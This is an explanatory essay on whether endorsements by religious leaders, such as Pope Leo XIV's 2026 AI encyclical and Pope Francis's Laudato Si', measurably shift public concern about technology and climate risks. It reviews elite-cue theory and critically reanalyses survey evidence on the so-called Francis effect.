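# Do endorsements from religious and moral leaders shift public concern about technology risks?

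## What would it mean for a leader's words to shift public concern, and why might they?

Popes, bishops and other religious and moral leaders often speak publicly about the risks of technology, and have made statements on climate change, nuclear weapons, vaccines and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Political scientists treat such statements as elite cues, which are signals from prominent people or institutions about what to think on an issue. People may use these cues instead of studying the issue themselves. Much of the evidence on whether the cues change what the public believes and fears comes from surveys of Americans.

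On May 25, 2026, Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope to the Catholic Church, often addressed to everyone. According to the Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo said that AI "needs to be disarmed" and that he chose this strong word to attract attention and awaken consciences. He also said that the Church has no technical answers and does not want to displace those with expertise. When a pope who disclaims technical knowledge tells the world that a technology is dangerous, we can ask who changes their mind, about what, and how we would know.

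### What could change

A parishioner who hears about the encyclical on the radio learns that the pope has written about AI (awareness). She may come to think that AI really could do large-scale damage (belief that the risk is real). Or she may have already believed that and now think the problem is more serious. That is a change in concern, meaning how serious a person thinks a risk is. She may start to favor stricter laws (policy support), and she may write to her senator or vote on the issue (action).

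Any of these can change without the others, so it matters a lot which one a survey measures. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, studied *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. Their questions covered belief (whether global warming is happening), moral framing (whether it is a religious issue) and policy support (whether Congress, the president, companies and citizens should do more about it). None measured how serious people think the problem is, so even a large change on all of them would be only indirect evidence about concern.

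The link between opinion and action seems especially weak. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), the political scientist John Zaller discusses research by Gabriel Lenz on American presidents and presidential candidates. Lenz found that these leaders can bring their supporters around to their positions on major issues, but that the supporters then give those positions little weight when they vote. In Zaller's words, they "parrot the party line, but do not vote it." If that holds for party leaders, who ask for votes directly, a rise in concern after a papal statement may not turn into political pressure.

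Agreement with a leader also doesn't by itself show that the leader changed anyone's mind. YouGov (2026) found in April 2026 that 48% of Americans agreed more with Pope Leo about the war in Iran, while 28% agreed more with President Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance. Many of the 48% may have opposed the war before the pope spoke. To show that he shifted opinion, one has to compare what people think now with what they would have thought had he stayed silent, and nobody can observe the second directly.

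### Why take a view of a technical risk from a pope?

The simplest reason a leader's words might shift public concern is that most people do not have time to study AI or atmospheric chemistry. Lau and Redlawsk (2001) explain that people can process only so much information and have become good at using shortcuts to reach reasonable decisions with little effort. Asking what a trusted leader thinks is one such shortcut. Zaller similarly assumes that citizens face a confusingly large number of political issues, and that many adopt the positions of the figures they trust most. He mainly means party leaders, but his examples also include the singer Bono and the radio host Rush Limbaugh.

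If cues are shortcuts, they should matter less to people who know more about the policy. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested this in two large experiments on party cues. Giving people information about a policy weakened the cue's influence, but getting them to think harder did not. Applying this to religion is a guess, since both experiments concerned parties, but a plausible one. It would mean that a pope should have the most influence on risks that people know little about, however carefully they think.

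Relying on a leader's view as a shortcut makes sense only if the leader seems reliable on the subject. This trust, called source credibility, is different from reverence. Before *Laudato Si'*, the survey that Schonfeld and Winter-Levy used asked Americans how far they trusted Francis as a source of information about global warming, on a scale from 1 to 4. Catholics who went to church every week averaged 2.83 and everyone else averaged 2.53, a difference that was not statistically significant. So the people one would expect to revere a pope most trusted him on this subject about as much as other people did. Popularity is also a poor measure of source credibility. Scanlon (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Leo led Trump by 54 points in net favorability just after *Magnifica Humanitas* came out, which shows that Americans like him but is little evidence of whether they would take his word on AI.

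A pope may be more able than other religious leaders to shift public concern. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy point out that Catholicism has a single universal representative who speaks for about 1.2 billion people, that it teaches the need for mediation between God and the faithful, and that the Church expects Catholics to sincerely embrace an encyclical's teaching, with some leeway on its more specific judgments. But institutional religion has lost some of its influence, and Americans identify strongly with their parties. Catholics may follow the pope on doctrine but ignore him on issues that look political.

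Schonfeld and Winter-Levy distinguish two channels through which a leader's message could influence people who listen. The factual channel changes what people believe to be true about a risk, and the moral channel changes whether they see the risk as a matter of right and wrong or of religious duty. Francis tried both, telling readers that there was a very solid scientific consensus on warming and telling Christians that protecting creation was not an optional part of their faith. Leo's disclaimer about technical answers suggests that he was relying mostly on the moral channel, although his address also contained factual claims, for instance that algorithms can block people's access to healthcare and employment on the basis of tainted data.

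The distinction matters because the two channels depend on different kinds of trust. Someone can trust a pope's judgment of right and wrong and still doubt that he knows anything about neural networks. That person could come to see AI as a moral issue without thinking it any more dangerous than before.

Group identity complicates this. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) tried to explain why white men in the United States fear various risks less than women and minorities do. They proposed identity-protective cognition, in which people accept or reject claims about risk so as to stay in line with a group they belong to. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* adds that the gap came from a group of extreme skeptics, who made up less than a sixth of the population, and disappeared outside that group. The motive is understandable, because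 one person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate but can have a large effect on how that person gets along with friends and family.

People belong to several groups at once, which complicates the effect of a religious cue. They face cross-pressure when their religious leader and political party say opposite things, as Catholic Republicans did during the Iran war. YouGov found that Republicans sided with Trump and Vance over the pope by 66% to 10%, while Catholics sided with the pope by 42% to 31%. Party seems to have divided people much more sharply than religion did, but the two groups overlap, and these figures alone do not show which side Catholic Republicans took.

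### Hearing a message and accepting it

The best-known account of how cues shape opinions is the Receive-Accept-Sample model, from Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In this model, a message changes someone's opinion only if that person receives it and then accepts it. *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) explains that reception depends on how closely a person follows politics and how intense the message is. Acceptance depends on whether the message fits the person's values and loyalties.

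The arithmetic is simple and surprisingly useful. Take 1,000 people and suppose that 30% of them hear a pope's statement about AI. That is 300 people. Suppose that 10% of those who hear it accept it, in the sense that they go from unconcerned to concerned. That is 30 people, or 3% of the original 1,000, so public concern rises by 3 points:

0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03

Because the two numbers are multiplied, a low value for either one limits the result. If listeners were as receptive as before but only 10% of the public heard the statement, concern would rise by one point.

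A 3-point change is also hard to detect in a poll. The margin of error, which allows for chance in who was sampled, is about 3 points either way for a poll of 1,000 people and more than 4 for the change between two such polls. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 50% to 53%, a pollster would need to interview roughly 4,400 people each time. So an ordinary poll that shows no change after a papal statement is weak evidence that the statement had no effect.

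According to Masaryk University's *John Zaller's RAS Model*, Zaller also claimed that people resist arguments that clash with their predispositions only to the extent that they have the contextual information needed to notice the clash. Politically attentive people have more of that information, so they should be the most likely both to hear an unwelcome message and to reject it.

The evidence for this part of the model is mixed. Dobrzynska and Blais tested it on the 1988 Canadian election, which parties fought almost entirely over free trade with the United States. Reception worked roughly as predicted, with 65% of the most aware third of voters knowing where the parties stood, against 30% of the least aware third. But the most aware voters were no more likely than others to bring their opinion on free trade into line with their predispositions. This is only one case, and Dobrzynska and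 Blais complain that the model's failures are easy to explain away afterward because its predictions vary with how intense and how familiar a message is. The multiplication above holds either way, since it depends only on the two steps and not on who resists most.

Zaller still defends the core of the model but thinks his book overstated how much leaders shape opinion. Some attitudes, like hatred of taxes, barely respond to leaders. Politicians also choose their positions partly by guessing what the public will want, so they are sometimes following opinion when they appear to be leading it. This second problem seems smaller for a pope, who does not face reelection, but it still applies.

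The last part of the model, sampling, describes how people answer survey questions. On Zaller's account, most people do not have a ready-made opinion on each issue. They answer "by averaging across the considerations that are immediately salient or accessible to them," as MIT OpenCourseWare words his response axiom. Answers can therefore shift through priming, which brings an existing belief to mind so that it weighs more in an answer, without changing the belief. For example, a Catholic who already thinks that people have a duty to protect the vulnerable may report more worry about AI just after someone mentions the pope, but her answer may be back where it was the next week.

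### When another leader answers back

When a pope speaks on a political subject, he usually faces counter-cues, which are opposing signals from other trusted sources, such as a party leader who disputes what he has said. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the reception-acceptance model to cover this kind of case, with two opposing flows of messages. To resist the pope's message at the acceptance step, people need to know that it conflicts with what their side thinks, and a counter-cue can give them that information.

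This version of the example splits the public into two parties of equal size. Before the pope's statement, 70% of Party A and 40% of Party B are concerned about AI. In each party, 30% hear the statement. The table shows the results under different assumptions about Party B, with Party A's acceptance rate staying at the original 10%.

| What happens | Party A concerned | Party B concerned | Gap | Everyone |
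|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the statement | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 55% |
| Party B also accepts at 10% | 73% | 43% | 30 points | 58% |
| A counter-cue cuts Party B's acceptance to 2% | 73% | 40.6% | 32.4 points | 56.8% |
| The message lifts Party B by 3 points and its leader's reply lowers it by 4 | 73% | 39% | 34 points | 56% |
| The message itself drives Party B down by 1 point | 73% | 39% | 34 points | 56% |

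With acceptance in Party B down to 2%, the parties have polarized. Polarization is a widening gap between groups, and it can occur even when every group moves in the same direction, as happens here. Nobody has become less concerned because of the pope. Backlash is a stronger claim, that a message has moved people away from the position it argues for. The table shows why it is a mistake to treat evidence of polarization as evidence of backlash, as people often do.

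*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) describes an experiment in which some people read an opinion piece by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, in favor of a flat tax. Among participants recruited online, support rose by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats, on a scale from 1 to 7. Republicans already liked the idea more, so the gap between the parties grew by about 0.6 of a point even though Paul had persuaded people on both sides.

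Backlash seems to be rare when people read arguments and evidence. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, would call it backlash if, for example, a message arguing for more concern left a person expressing less concern than they would have without it. They looked for this in three experiments, one of which surveyed 2,122 Americans about gun control shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, when tempers were high. Some participants saw evidence for stricter laws and others saw evidence against. On average, neither supporters nor opponents of stricter laws moved away from the evidence they saw, though Guess and Coppock admit that averages can hide a few individuals who did. There is at least one known exception. *Confronting core issues* describes an experiment that challenged people's most deeply held positions and found that their attitudes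 hardened, but only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

Coppock's claim that people of all kinds move the same way applies only to persuasive information, meaning facts and arguments that push in some direction. It doesn't apply to group cues, which tell people which groups support what and can split them. In *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, Coppock (2025) reanalyzed a set of experiments and found that when a party backs a policy, support rises among its followers and falls among its opponents. An encyclical contains a great deal of argument, but most people will never read it. They may hear little more than "the pope is worried about AI," which is a group cue and could push people away from his view if they see him as belonging to the other side.

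There is a further complication in the last two rows of the table, which have identical numbers and different causes. *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), an experiment by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand, suggests that the distinction is a live one. They showed Americans persuasive messages on 24 policy issues and told some of them that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leaders' positions moved people, often by more than the messages did. Yet the messages worked just as well on people who knew that their leader disagreed. On this evidence a counter-cue is less like a shield and more like a second push from the other direction. (The experiment gave only the leaders' positions, without the talking points that partisan media would normally add, so a real counter-campaign might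 do more.)

If a party ends up less concerned because its leader answered the pope, that isn't strictly backlash, since the pope's own message still raised concern. But the leader would have had nothing to answer if the pope had kept quiet, so a pope deciding whether to speak would presumably care about the combined effect of his message and the reply.

### How would we know?

The cheapest research design is to survey people after a statement and compare those who have heard of it with those who have not. This measures awareness and shows who the message reached, but it is bad at showing cause, because people who hear about encyclicals differ from people who don't. For example, they follow the news more, and people who follow politics are already more divided. Zaller used a 2008 survey of registered voters to show that Democrats and Republicans disagreed most among the best informed, on global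 warming as well as on taxes, abortion and Iraq. So a researcher who compares hearers with non-hearers should expect a wider partisan gap among the hearers even if the statement had no effect. Statistical adjustment for education or news habits helps, but it can correct only for differences the researcher has measured.

Results from such comparisons are often standardized coefficients. A coefficient of 0.1 means that when one measure is higher by one standard deviation (the typical spread of people's answers), the other tends to be a tenth of a standard deviation higher. On a yes-or-no question where opinion splits evenly, a standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so a shift of a tenth of one is about 5 points.

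A panel survey questions the same people at two or more times. Comparing each person's answers over time removes fixed differences between people, but not the effects of other events between the interviews. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy used interviews from March and October 2015, before and after *Laudato Si'*, to compare the change among Catholics who attended church weekly with the change among everyone else. If concern had risen by 6 points in the first group and by 4 in the second, the estimate of the pope's effect would be the difference, 2 points.

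That estimate of 2 points could be too high or too low. It is too high if some other event between March and October raised concern more among churchgoing Catholics than among other people. It is too low if the encyclical also raised concern in the comparison group, who had heard about it too. If Francis raised concern by 1 point among everyone else, his effect on churchgoing Catholics was 3 points. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy expect many of their own estimates to be too low for this reason. Panels also lose people between waves, which can leave a small and unrepresentative sample.

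Randomized experiments provide the clearest evidence about cause. A researcher decides at random who sees a message, so the two groups differ only by chance, and a large enough sample keeps those differences small. But experiments are less realistic than ordinary life. Everyone in the treatment group receives the message, so an experiment measures acceptance but not reception, meaning whether the message would have reached people in the first place. Most experiments also measure opinion very soon after the message. According to *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment*, the great majority of party-cue experiments record opinions in the same survey that delivers the cue, so priming could account for some of their findings. Artificial cues may also be stronger than real ones. *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, a summary of a 2025 experiment by Rasmus Skytte,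 reports that party cues as they appear in actual news coverage barely changed most people's views on policy.

Coppock finds that a single op-ed or video typically moves opinion by about 5 points among the people who see it, and that a third to a half of that effect remains after ten days. If a papal statement were about as persuasive and 30% of the public heard it, concern would rise by roughly 1.5 points at first and be 0.5 to 0.75 points above its old level ten days later. The effect could be larger for an encyclical, which may reach people repeatedly through months of news coverage and sermons, but we can't estimate how much larger from experiments that show people one message on one day.

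## Did Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical raise concern about climate change?

*Laudato Si'* received that kind of repeated coverage. Pope Francis published it on June 18, 2015, kept speaking about climate change for months, and visited the United States in September. American researchers knew well in advance that the encyclical was coming, so they could survey people before and after its release. Their results are better evidence than anything we have on other religious statements about a global risk, but they are harder to interpret than readers of the headlines would have thought.

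### What Francis claimed and what his supporters expected

Extracts in Carbon Brief's *Papal Encyclical* (2015) show Francis citing a scientific consensus on warming and attributing most of it to greenhouse gases "released mainly as a result of human activity." He granted that volcanoes and the solar cycle also play a part. He argued that rich countries owe poor ones an "ecological debt" and that duties to future generations are a basic question of justice. According to Scientific American's *Pope Francis Backs Science, Warns of Climate Risk*, he expected developing countries to suffer the worst effects. He wanted countries to replace fossil fuels without delay and sign enforceable international agreements, but he distrusted carbon credits, which he thought could become a ploy to maintain excessive consumption.

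Pope Francis's supporters had high hopes for the encyclical. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy quote Christiana Figueres, then the UN's top climate official, who expected it to "have a major impact," and a papal biographer who called it "a game-changer." In Popular Science's *Pope Francis’ Climate Change Epiphany*, the atmospheric scientist Katharine Hayhoe suggested that Francis might do more to convey the urgency of climate change than scientists had in three decades.

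### The Yale and George Mason panel

The most cited evidence comes from a panel survey by Edward Maibach, Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues at George Mason and Yale universities, who published their results in November 2015 as *The Francis Effect*. *Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans* (Myers, Roser-Renouf and colleagues, 2017) reports that 1,263 adults answered questions about global warming in the first wave, and 905 of them gave usable answers in the second. Those who dropped out tended to be slightly younger, less educated and more certain that global warming is happening.

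The first wave almost certainly ran from February 27 to March 10, more than three months before the encyclical. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy also say early March, and Myers and colleagues give the exact dates in their methods section, although their abstract puts the wave two months before the encyclical. The second wave ran from September 30 to October 19, so other events in the roughly seven months between the waves could also have changed people's answers.

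EnviroNews Nigeria's *Pope Francis influenced US’ climate conversation, says report* lists the main results, shown in the first two columns of figures below. The last column is a rough estimate of the change among non-Catholics, calculated from Catholics' 24.5% share of the panel. For example, worry rose by 8 points overall and 11 points among Catholics, so it must have risen by about (8 − 0.245 × 11) / 0.755 = 7 points among everyone else.

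| View of global warming | All Americans, March to October | Catholics, March to October | Non-Catholics, estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is happening | 62% to 66% | 64% to 74% | +2 |
| Worried about it | 51% to 59% | 53% to 64% | +7 |
| Very or extremely important personally | 19% to 26% | 15% to 23% | +7 |
| It will harm the world's poor | 49% to 61% | 42% to 62% | +9 |
| It will harm people in the United States | 48% to 57% | 45% to 58% | +8 |
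| It is a moral issue | 32% to 38% | 34% to 42% | +5 |
| It is a social fairness issue | 21% to 29% | 21% to 25% | +9 |
| It is a religious issue | 8% to 12% | 6% to 13% | +3 |

Worry, the closest measure here to concern, clearly rose. But it rose almost as much among non-Catholics, with a difference of only about 4 points. The panel included just 222 Catholics, according to Commonweal, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The difference was larger for the belief that global warming is happening (8 points) and the belief that it will harm the world's poor (about 11 points). Harm to the poor was one of Francis's main themes, so this fits the idea that some Catholics were listening to him.

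Many people were more worried after seven months, but the other views Francis argued for gained little or no support. Commonweal reports that 56% of Catholics blamed human activity for global warming in October, one point fewer than in March, even though he had addressed the cause directly. Myers and colleagues report only small changes in support for national climate policies.

Maibach's team also asked people whether the pope had influenced them, and 35% of Catholics and 17% of all Americans said he had, though most of those Catholics said only "a little." Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect* credited "one speech" with a shift of 10 to 20 points, but the survey compared two dates seven months apart and could not isolate the effect of any speech.

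A second survey, taken in the same weeks of October, found smaller increases. Leiserowitz and Maibach (2015), in *Climate Change in the American Mind*, questioned a separate sample of 1,330 adults and compared their answers with those of the people surveyed in March. Worry rose by 5 points, against 8 in the panel, and the share who expected global warming to harm people in developing countries rose by 9 points, against 15. One possible reason is that panel members had already spent about 26 minutes answering questions about global warming in March, which may have made them pay more attention to the subject over the summer.

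The two surveys give conflicting evidence on whether Francis led Catholics to see climate change as a matter of social fairness. In the panel, the share of Catholics who saw global warming as a fairness issue rose by 4 points, about half the rise among the public as a whole. In the comparison with the separate sample, it rose by 10 points among Catholics and only 2 among non-Catholics. Results based on two or three hundred Catholics will often conflict like this, so no single one deserves much weight.

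In the separate sample, 19% of Catholics and 5% of non-Catholics said the pope's position had made them more concerned. Only 4% of all Americans said they had changed their opinion about global warming in the past year, but people can become more worried without thinking of it as a change of opinion. People are also bad at knowing what has influenced them, so their own accounts are weak evidence of the pope's effect.

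### Did churchgoing Catholics change more?

If the pope caused some of the rise, it should be largest among the people most likely to hear his message and take it seriously. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy tested this in a working paper that reanalyzed the panel, focusing on Catholics who attended church at least weekly. They first looked at whether people wanted more done about global warming, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their model has one term for being Catholic, one for attending church weekly and one for the combination of the two. The combination term was 0.27 and was statistically significant at the .05 level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this large less than one time in 20.

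It's easy to misread the 0.27 as the difference between weekly Mass-goers and everyone else. To compare weekly Mass-goers with non-Catholics who did not attend church weekly, one has to add all three terms:

−0.108 − 0.075 + 0.270 = 0.087

So support for action rose by about 0.09 of a point more among weekly Mass-goers than among these non-Catholics, which is very little on a five-point scale. Compared with Catholics who went to church less often, the difference was about 0.2. The 0.27 is larger because it measures how much more churchgoing mattered among Catholics than among other people. This is a sensible measure because it removes whatever was affecting churchgoers in general, but it makes the change sound bigger than it was.

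The other results are less certain. Weekly Mass-goers also became more likely than others to see global warming as a religious issue (p = .067), which just misses the usual .05 threshold. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy found little effect among Catholics overall on belief that global warming is happening. They then looked only at people who had been skeptical in March, reasoning that the pope could do little to convince those who already agreed with him. In this group, weekly Mass-goers became more certain than others that global warming is happening (p = .079).

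That analysis included only 181 skeptics. If about a quarter of them were Catholic, as in the panel as a whole, around 45 were Catholic, and only some of those went to Mass every week. The result could therefore depend on a couple of dozen people or fewer. All three results are in the direction one would expect if the pope had an effect, which is some evidence that he did, but they all come from the same small group of Mass-goers.

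Schonfeld and Winter-Levy also examined how the pope influenced people's policy preferences. People who became more certain that global warming was happening also became more supportive of action, but coming to see it as a religious issue did not predict more support. They conclude that the pope influenced people's policy preferences only by changing their factual beliefs about global warming.

This conclusion seems too strong. Certainty and policy support changed over the same seven months, so we can't tell which changed first or whether something else caused both. The religious question was also a narrow measure of the moral channel. In October, 42% of Catholics in the panel called global warming a moral issue but only 13% called it a religious one, so a Catholic could accept Francis's moral argument and still not call the issue religious. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy also measured certainty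 on a nine-point scale but the religious question on a three-point scale, and coarser measures tend to make real relationships look weaker. Their result is a reason to take the factual channel seriously, but it does not show that the moral channel failed.

### Persuasion or priming?

Experiments avoid many of these problems. Jacobs describes one in *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis’ Climate Change Edict*. Jonathon Schuldt of Cornell University and colleagues ran it online with 1,212 American adults in May 2016, eleven months after the encyclical. Half of the participants saw a photograph of Francis and said how familiar they were with his views on climate change. Everyone then answered three questions about climate change.

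Among those who had just seen a photograph of the pope, 51% called climate change a moral issue, compared with 46% of the others. The difference was larger among Republicans, at 39% compared with 30%. The photograph also raised the share of people who felt personally responsible for contributing to climate change from 48% to 52%. That rise came from Democrats, whose share went from 56% to 64%, while the share of Republicans stayed at 36%.

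It's hard to see how this could be persuasion. The participants saw no argument and no statement of what the pope believed, so they had little new to be persuaded by. If they had been learning something, the effect should have been largest among those who knew least about his views. Schuldt's team found the opposite, with larger effects among people who already knew more. That is what we would expect from priming, since a photograph can only remind people of something they already know. (Almost 44% of participants said that they knew nothing at all about the pope's position, which also suggests that a large part of the public had never received the message.)

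Another possibility is that, after answering a question about the pope's views on climate change, people guess what the researchers hope to hear when asked whether climate change is a moral issue.

The word "lasting" in Jacobs's title is therefore misleading. The experiment measured an effect that appeared within minutes of seeing a photograph, and Schuldt's team did not test whether it was still there a week later. None of the three questions measured concern, and the experiment cannot show how much the encyclical itself changed opinion, because both halves of the sample had lived through the same eleven months of news about it. The results do suggest that Francis had created an association between himself and the morality of climate change, and that a reminder could bring it back to mind.

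### Did people who were already worried do more?

Perhaps the pope did more to get people who already agreed with him to act than to change minds. Myers and colleagues tested this with the same 905 panel members. They used the March survey to combine people's certainty, their worry and how bad they thought global warming was into one measure of attitude. They then checked whether this attitude predicted activism in October more strongly among people who had heard a lot from the pope, adjusting for each person's activism in March.

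Attitude was more strongly linked to some kinds of activism among people with high exposure to the pope's message. A one-unit difference in attitude (slightly more than a standard deviation) multiplied the odds of having rewarded a climate-friendly company by about 1.6 among people with low exposure and about 2.6 among people with high exposure. The pattern was similar for willingness to join a campaign and for avoiding the products of companies that oppose climate measures, though the result for avoiding products was only marginally significant. The difference between low and high exposure was not significant for contacting government officials, which takes more effort and probably matters more to politicians.

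Activism across the whole panel barely changed. The share who had contacted an official went from 9.0% to 8.8%, and the share who had rewarded a company went from 27.7% to 28.8%. Average willingness to join a campaign was 2.22 on a five-point scale both times. If the pope activated some worried people, they were too few to change the totals much.

Myers and colleagues acknowledge that the link may not be causal, since they measured exposure to the pope's message instead of assigning it at random. They note that comparing each person with their own earlier answers rules out some explanations, such as a habit of giving high answers. But activism could have led to exposure, since someone who became more active over the summer for other reasons would probably have read more climate news and so come across the pope more often. The questions about companies and officials covered the previous 12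 months, so for people answering in October, about two-thirds of that period came before the encyclical.

### What else happened in 2015

The panel measured the combined effect of the encyclical and Francis's visit to the United States, so the encyclical's own effect is difficult to isolate. Francis spent five days in the country in September and addressed Congress and the UN General Assembly before the panel's second wave began on September 30.

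Polling from before the visit suggests that the encyclical alone had some effect. A 2015 YouGov poll taken soon after publication found that 61% of Catholics thought human activity was causing climate change, up from 53% in mid-May. However, YouGov had seen a similar rise after NASA and the US weather and ocean agency, NOAA, reported on global temperatures that January, and that rise soon disappeared. The October panel found no rise in belief in a human cause since March, so the encyclical's effect on that belief may have faded too.

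Schonfeld and Winter-Levy also looked at Europe, where the pope's American visit should have mattered less. They compared survey answers from people in Hungary, Israel, Lithuania, Poland and Portugal who were interviewed in the 15 days before the encyclical with answers from those interviewed in the 15 days after. Catholics' ratings of how much they resembled someone who cares for nature rose about 0.26 points more than other people's, on a scale from 1 to 6. The short window left little time for other events to affect the answers. But the result was significant only at the looser .10 level, and caring about nature isn't the same as worrying about climate change.

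The upcoming UN climate talks in Paris are another possible explanation for the rise in concern. Climate Home News' *Pope takes climate debate mainstream in bullish intervention* noted that the encyclical came six months before countries were due to sign an agreement there. As early as March, George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *American Catholics Worry About Global Warming and Support U.S. Action* (2015) had pointed out that the pope would speak to the UN and Congress in the lead-up to the talks. News about Paris could have raised concern even among people who paid no attention to the pope. It's less clear why it would have affected Catholics more than others, so it explains the general rise better than the additional rise among Catholics.

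The weather may have mattered too. Brookings' *Doubt about the existence of warming drops among Americans* (2015) reports that the share of Americans who thought there was no solid evidence of global warming fell from 33% to 16% in 18 months. Among people who accepted that the planet was warming, 61% said that severe droughts had a very large effect on their view, about twice the share two years earlier. These self-reports deserve as much skepticism as those crediting the pope, but people cited drought at least as prominently.

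Belief in global warming had also been rising before Francis published the encyclical. *Belief in Global Warming Among Americans Gradually Increases* (Borick, Mills and Rabe, 2015) reported that the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of global warming grew from 55% in spring 2014 to 60% that fall and 63% in spring 2015. *Acceptance of Global Warming Reaches Highest Level Since 2008 Among Americans* (Borick, Rabe and Mills, 2015) put the share at 70% in fall 2015. Belief therefore rose 8 points in the year before the encyclical and 7 points in the half-year around it. The trend may have sped up a little, but much of the 7-point rise might have happened without the encyclical.

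CLOSUP's *Rabe and Mills discuss “the Francis effect” on global warming beliefs* (2015) reports that the most notable gains in those six months were among evangelical Christians. The researchers still thought the pope might have had some influence, and he may well have reached people outside his church. But if his authority were the main cause, one would expect the largest gains among Catholics.

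There is also a problem with the starting point. Leiserowitz and Maibach's earlier surveys show that worry dipped between October 2014 and March 2015:

| View of global warming | October 2014 | March 2015 | October 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is happening | 66% | 63% | 67% |
| Somewhat or very worried | 56% | 52% | 57% |
| Very worried | 11% | 11% | 16% |
| It will harm future generations | 64% | 63% | 70% |
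| Congress should do more | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| The US should cut emissions whatever other countries do | 57% | 56% | 62% |

Worry was 5 points higher than in March but only one point higher than a year earlier, a difference well within the margin of error. Much of the apparent rise may therefore have been a recovery from a dip in March, perhaps caused by the winter people had just been through. The panel has the same problem because its first wave was that March survey.

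Two changes don't fit this explanation. More people were very worried about climate change in October 2015 than a year earlier, and more expected it to harm future generations. But 15% had already been very worried in April 2014, so the rise in worry mostly returned the figure to an earlier level.

Schonfeld and Winter-Levy found a strong upward trend among people who were not weekly Mass-goers and suggest that the pope may have influenced them as well. That is possible, but the drought, the Paris talks and a recovery from the dip in March would all produce the same trend, and we can't tell from the surveys how much each contributed.

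### How large was the average effect?

We can put rough limits on the pope's effect. Suppose he affected only Catholics and caused all of the additional 4-point rise in worry among them in the panel. Catholics were about a quarter of the panel, so he would have raised worry in the whole country by about one point. If he caused the entire rise in worry, the figure is 5 points in the separate sample and 8 in the panel. The true effect was probably much closer to one point than to eight, given everything else that was happening and that worry had dipped by March. It could also have been zero, because the difference in worry between Catholics and others may have been due to chance.

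Other research gives little reason to expect a larger effect. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, knowing about the encyclical did not directly influence whether people believed that climate change disproportionately harms the poor. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics* reports that liberals who knew about the encyclical were more concerned than liberals who did not, while conservatives who knew about it were less concerned than those who did not. A small average effect could therefore hide larger shifts in opposite directions among liberals and conservatives.

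Landrum and Vasquez (2020) reviewed the published studies and public data in *Polarized U.S. publics, Pope Francis, and climate change*. They found correlational evidence of a similarly small overall "Francis Effect," with possibly temporary increases in concern about climate change, in the pope's credibility, and in the view that climate change is a moral issue.

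## Did the encyclical provoke a partisan backlash?

The main evidence that liberals and conservatives reacted to Pope Francis in opposite ways is a telephone survey that Nan Li and colleagues analyzed in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics*. They concluded that the pope's call "backfired" with conservatives. Li repeated the claim in a press release, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope’s Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change*, and Climate Home News wrote that Francis's intervention "only polarised the debate further." The survey shows a striking difference between people who had heard of the encyclical and people who had not, but it's much less clear that the encyclical caused that difference.

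### What the interviews showed

Interviewers spoke to 2,755 Americans between June 12 and July 2, 2015, about half of them before the encyclical came out on June 18 and half after. The total includes 711 extra Catholics, whom the researchers added to get more reliable estimates for that group. Before the release, 16% of people said they had heard of the pope's plan to issue an encyclical, and after it, 29% said they had heard or read about the encyclical itself.

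Li and colleagues counted both groups as aware. By those percentages, roughly a third of the "aware" people answered before the encyclical was published. Awareness here therefore means having come across some news about the encyclical, including criticism of it.

The main outcome was an index that averaged answers to three questions: how serious a problem climate change is, whether it is happening and humans are causing it, and whether most scientists think it is happening. Only the first strictly measures concern. The researchers separately asked whether climate change would affect the poor more than the better off. They combined party and ideology into one measure of political leaning, and adjusted for age, gender, race, education and use of partisan news.

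The table gives the most relevant results as standardized coefficients. A negative number in the second row means that more conservative people scored lower.

| | Climate index | Risk to the poor |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the encyclical | .01 | .06 |
| Conservative leaning | −.32 | −.21 |
| Use of conservative news | −.29 | −.19 |
| Had heard × conservative leaning | −.11 | −.09 |
| Had heard × conservative leaning × Catholic | 0 | .03 |

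On average, people who had heard of the encyclical scored no higher on the climate index than people who had not. They were slightly more likely to think that the poor would suffer most. (That small association is statistically significant, which is hard to square with Annenberg's report that knowing about the encyclical had no direct influence on this belief.)

The fourth row shows that left and right were further apart among people who had heard of the encyclical, and both of its figures are significant at the .001 level. Li and colleagues' plotted estimates show that liberals who had heard of it scored higher than other liberals, while conservatives who had heard of it scored lower than other conservatives, so the wider gap does not reflect greater concern on both sides.

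They describe these effects as small. That is true of the coefficients, but −.11 is not the difference between a conservative who had heard and one who had not. About 31% of the interviewees had heard, which gives awareness a standard deviation of 0.46. Going from not having heard to having heard is therefore a step of about 2.2 standard deviations. For someone one standard deviation more conservative than average, the difference in the climate index is roughly

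2.2 × 0.11 ≈ 0.24 standard deviations

That converts roughly to 12 percentage points on a yes-or-no question where opinion splits evenly, which suggests the pattern would matter a good deal if the encyclical had caused it.

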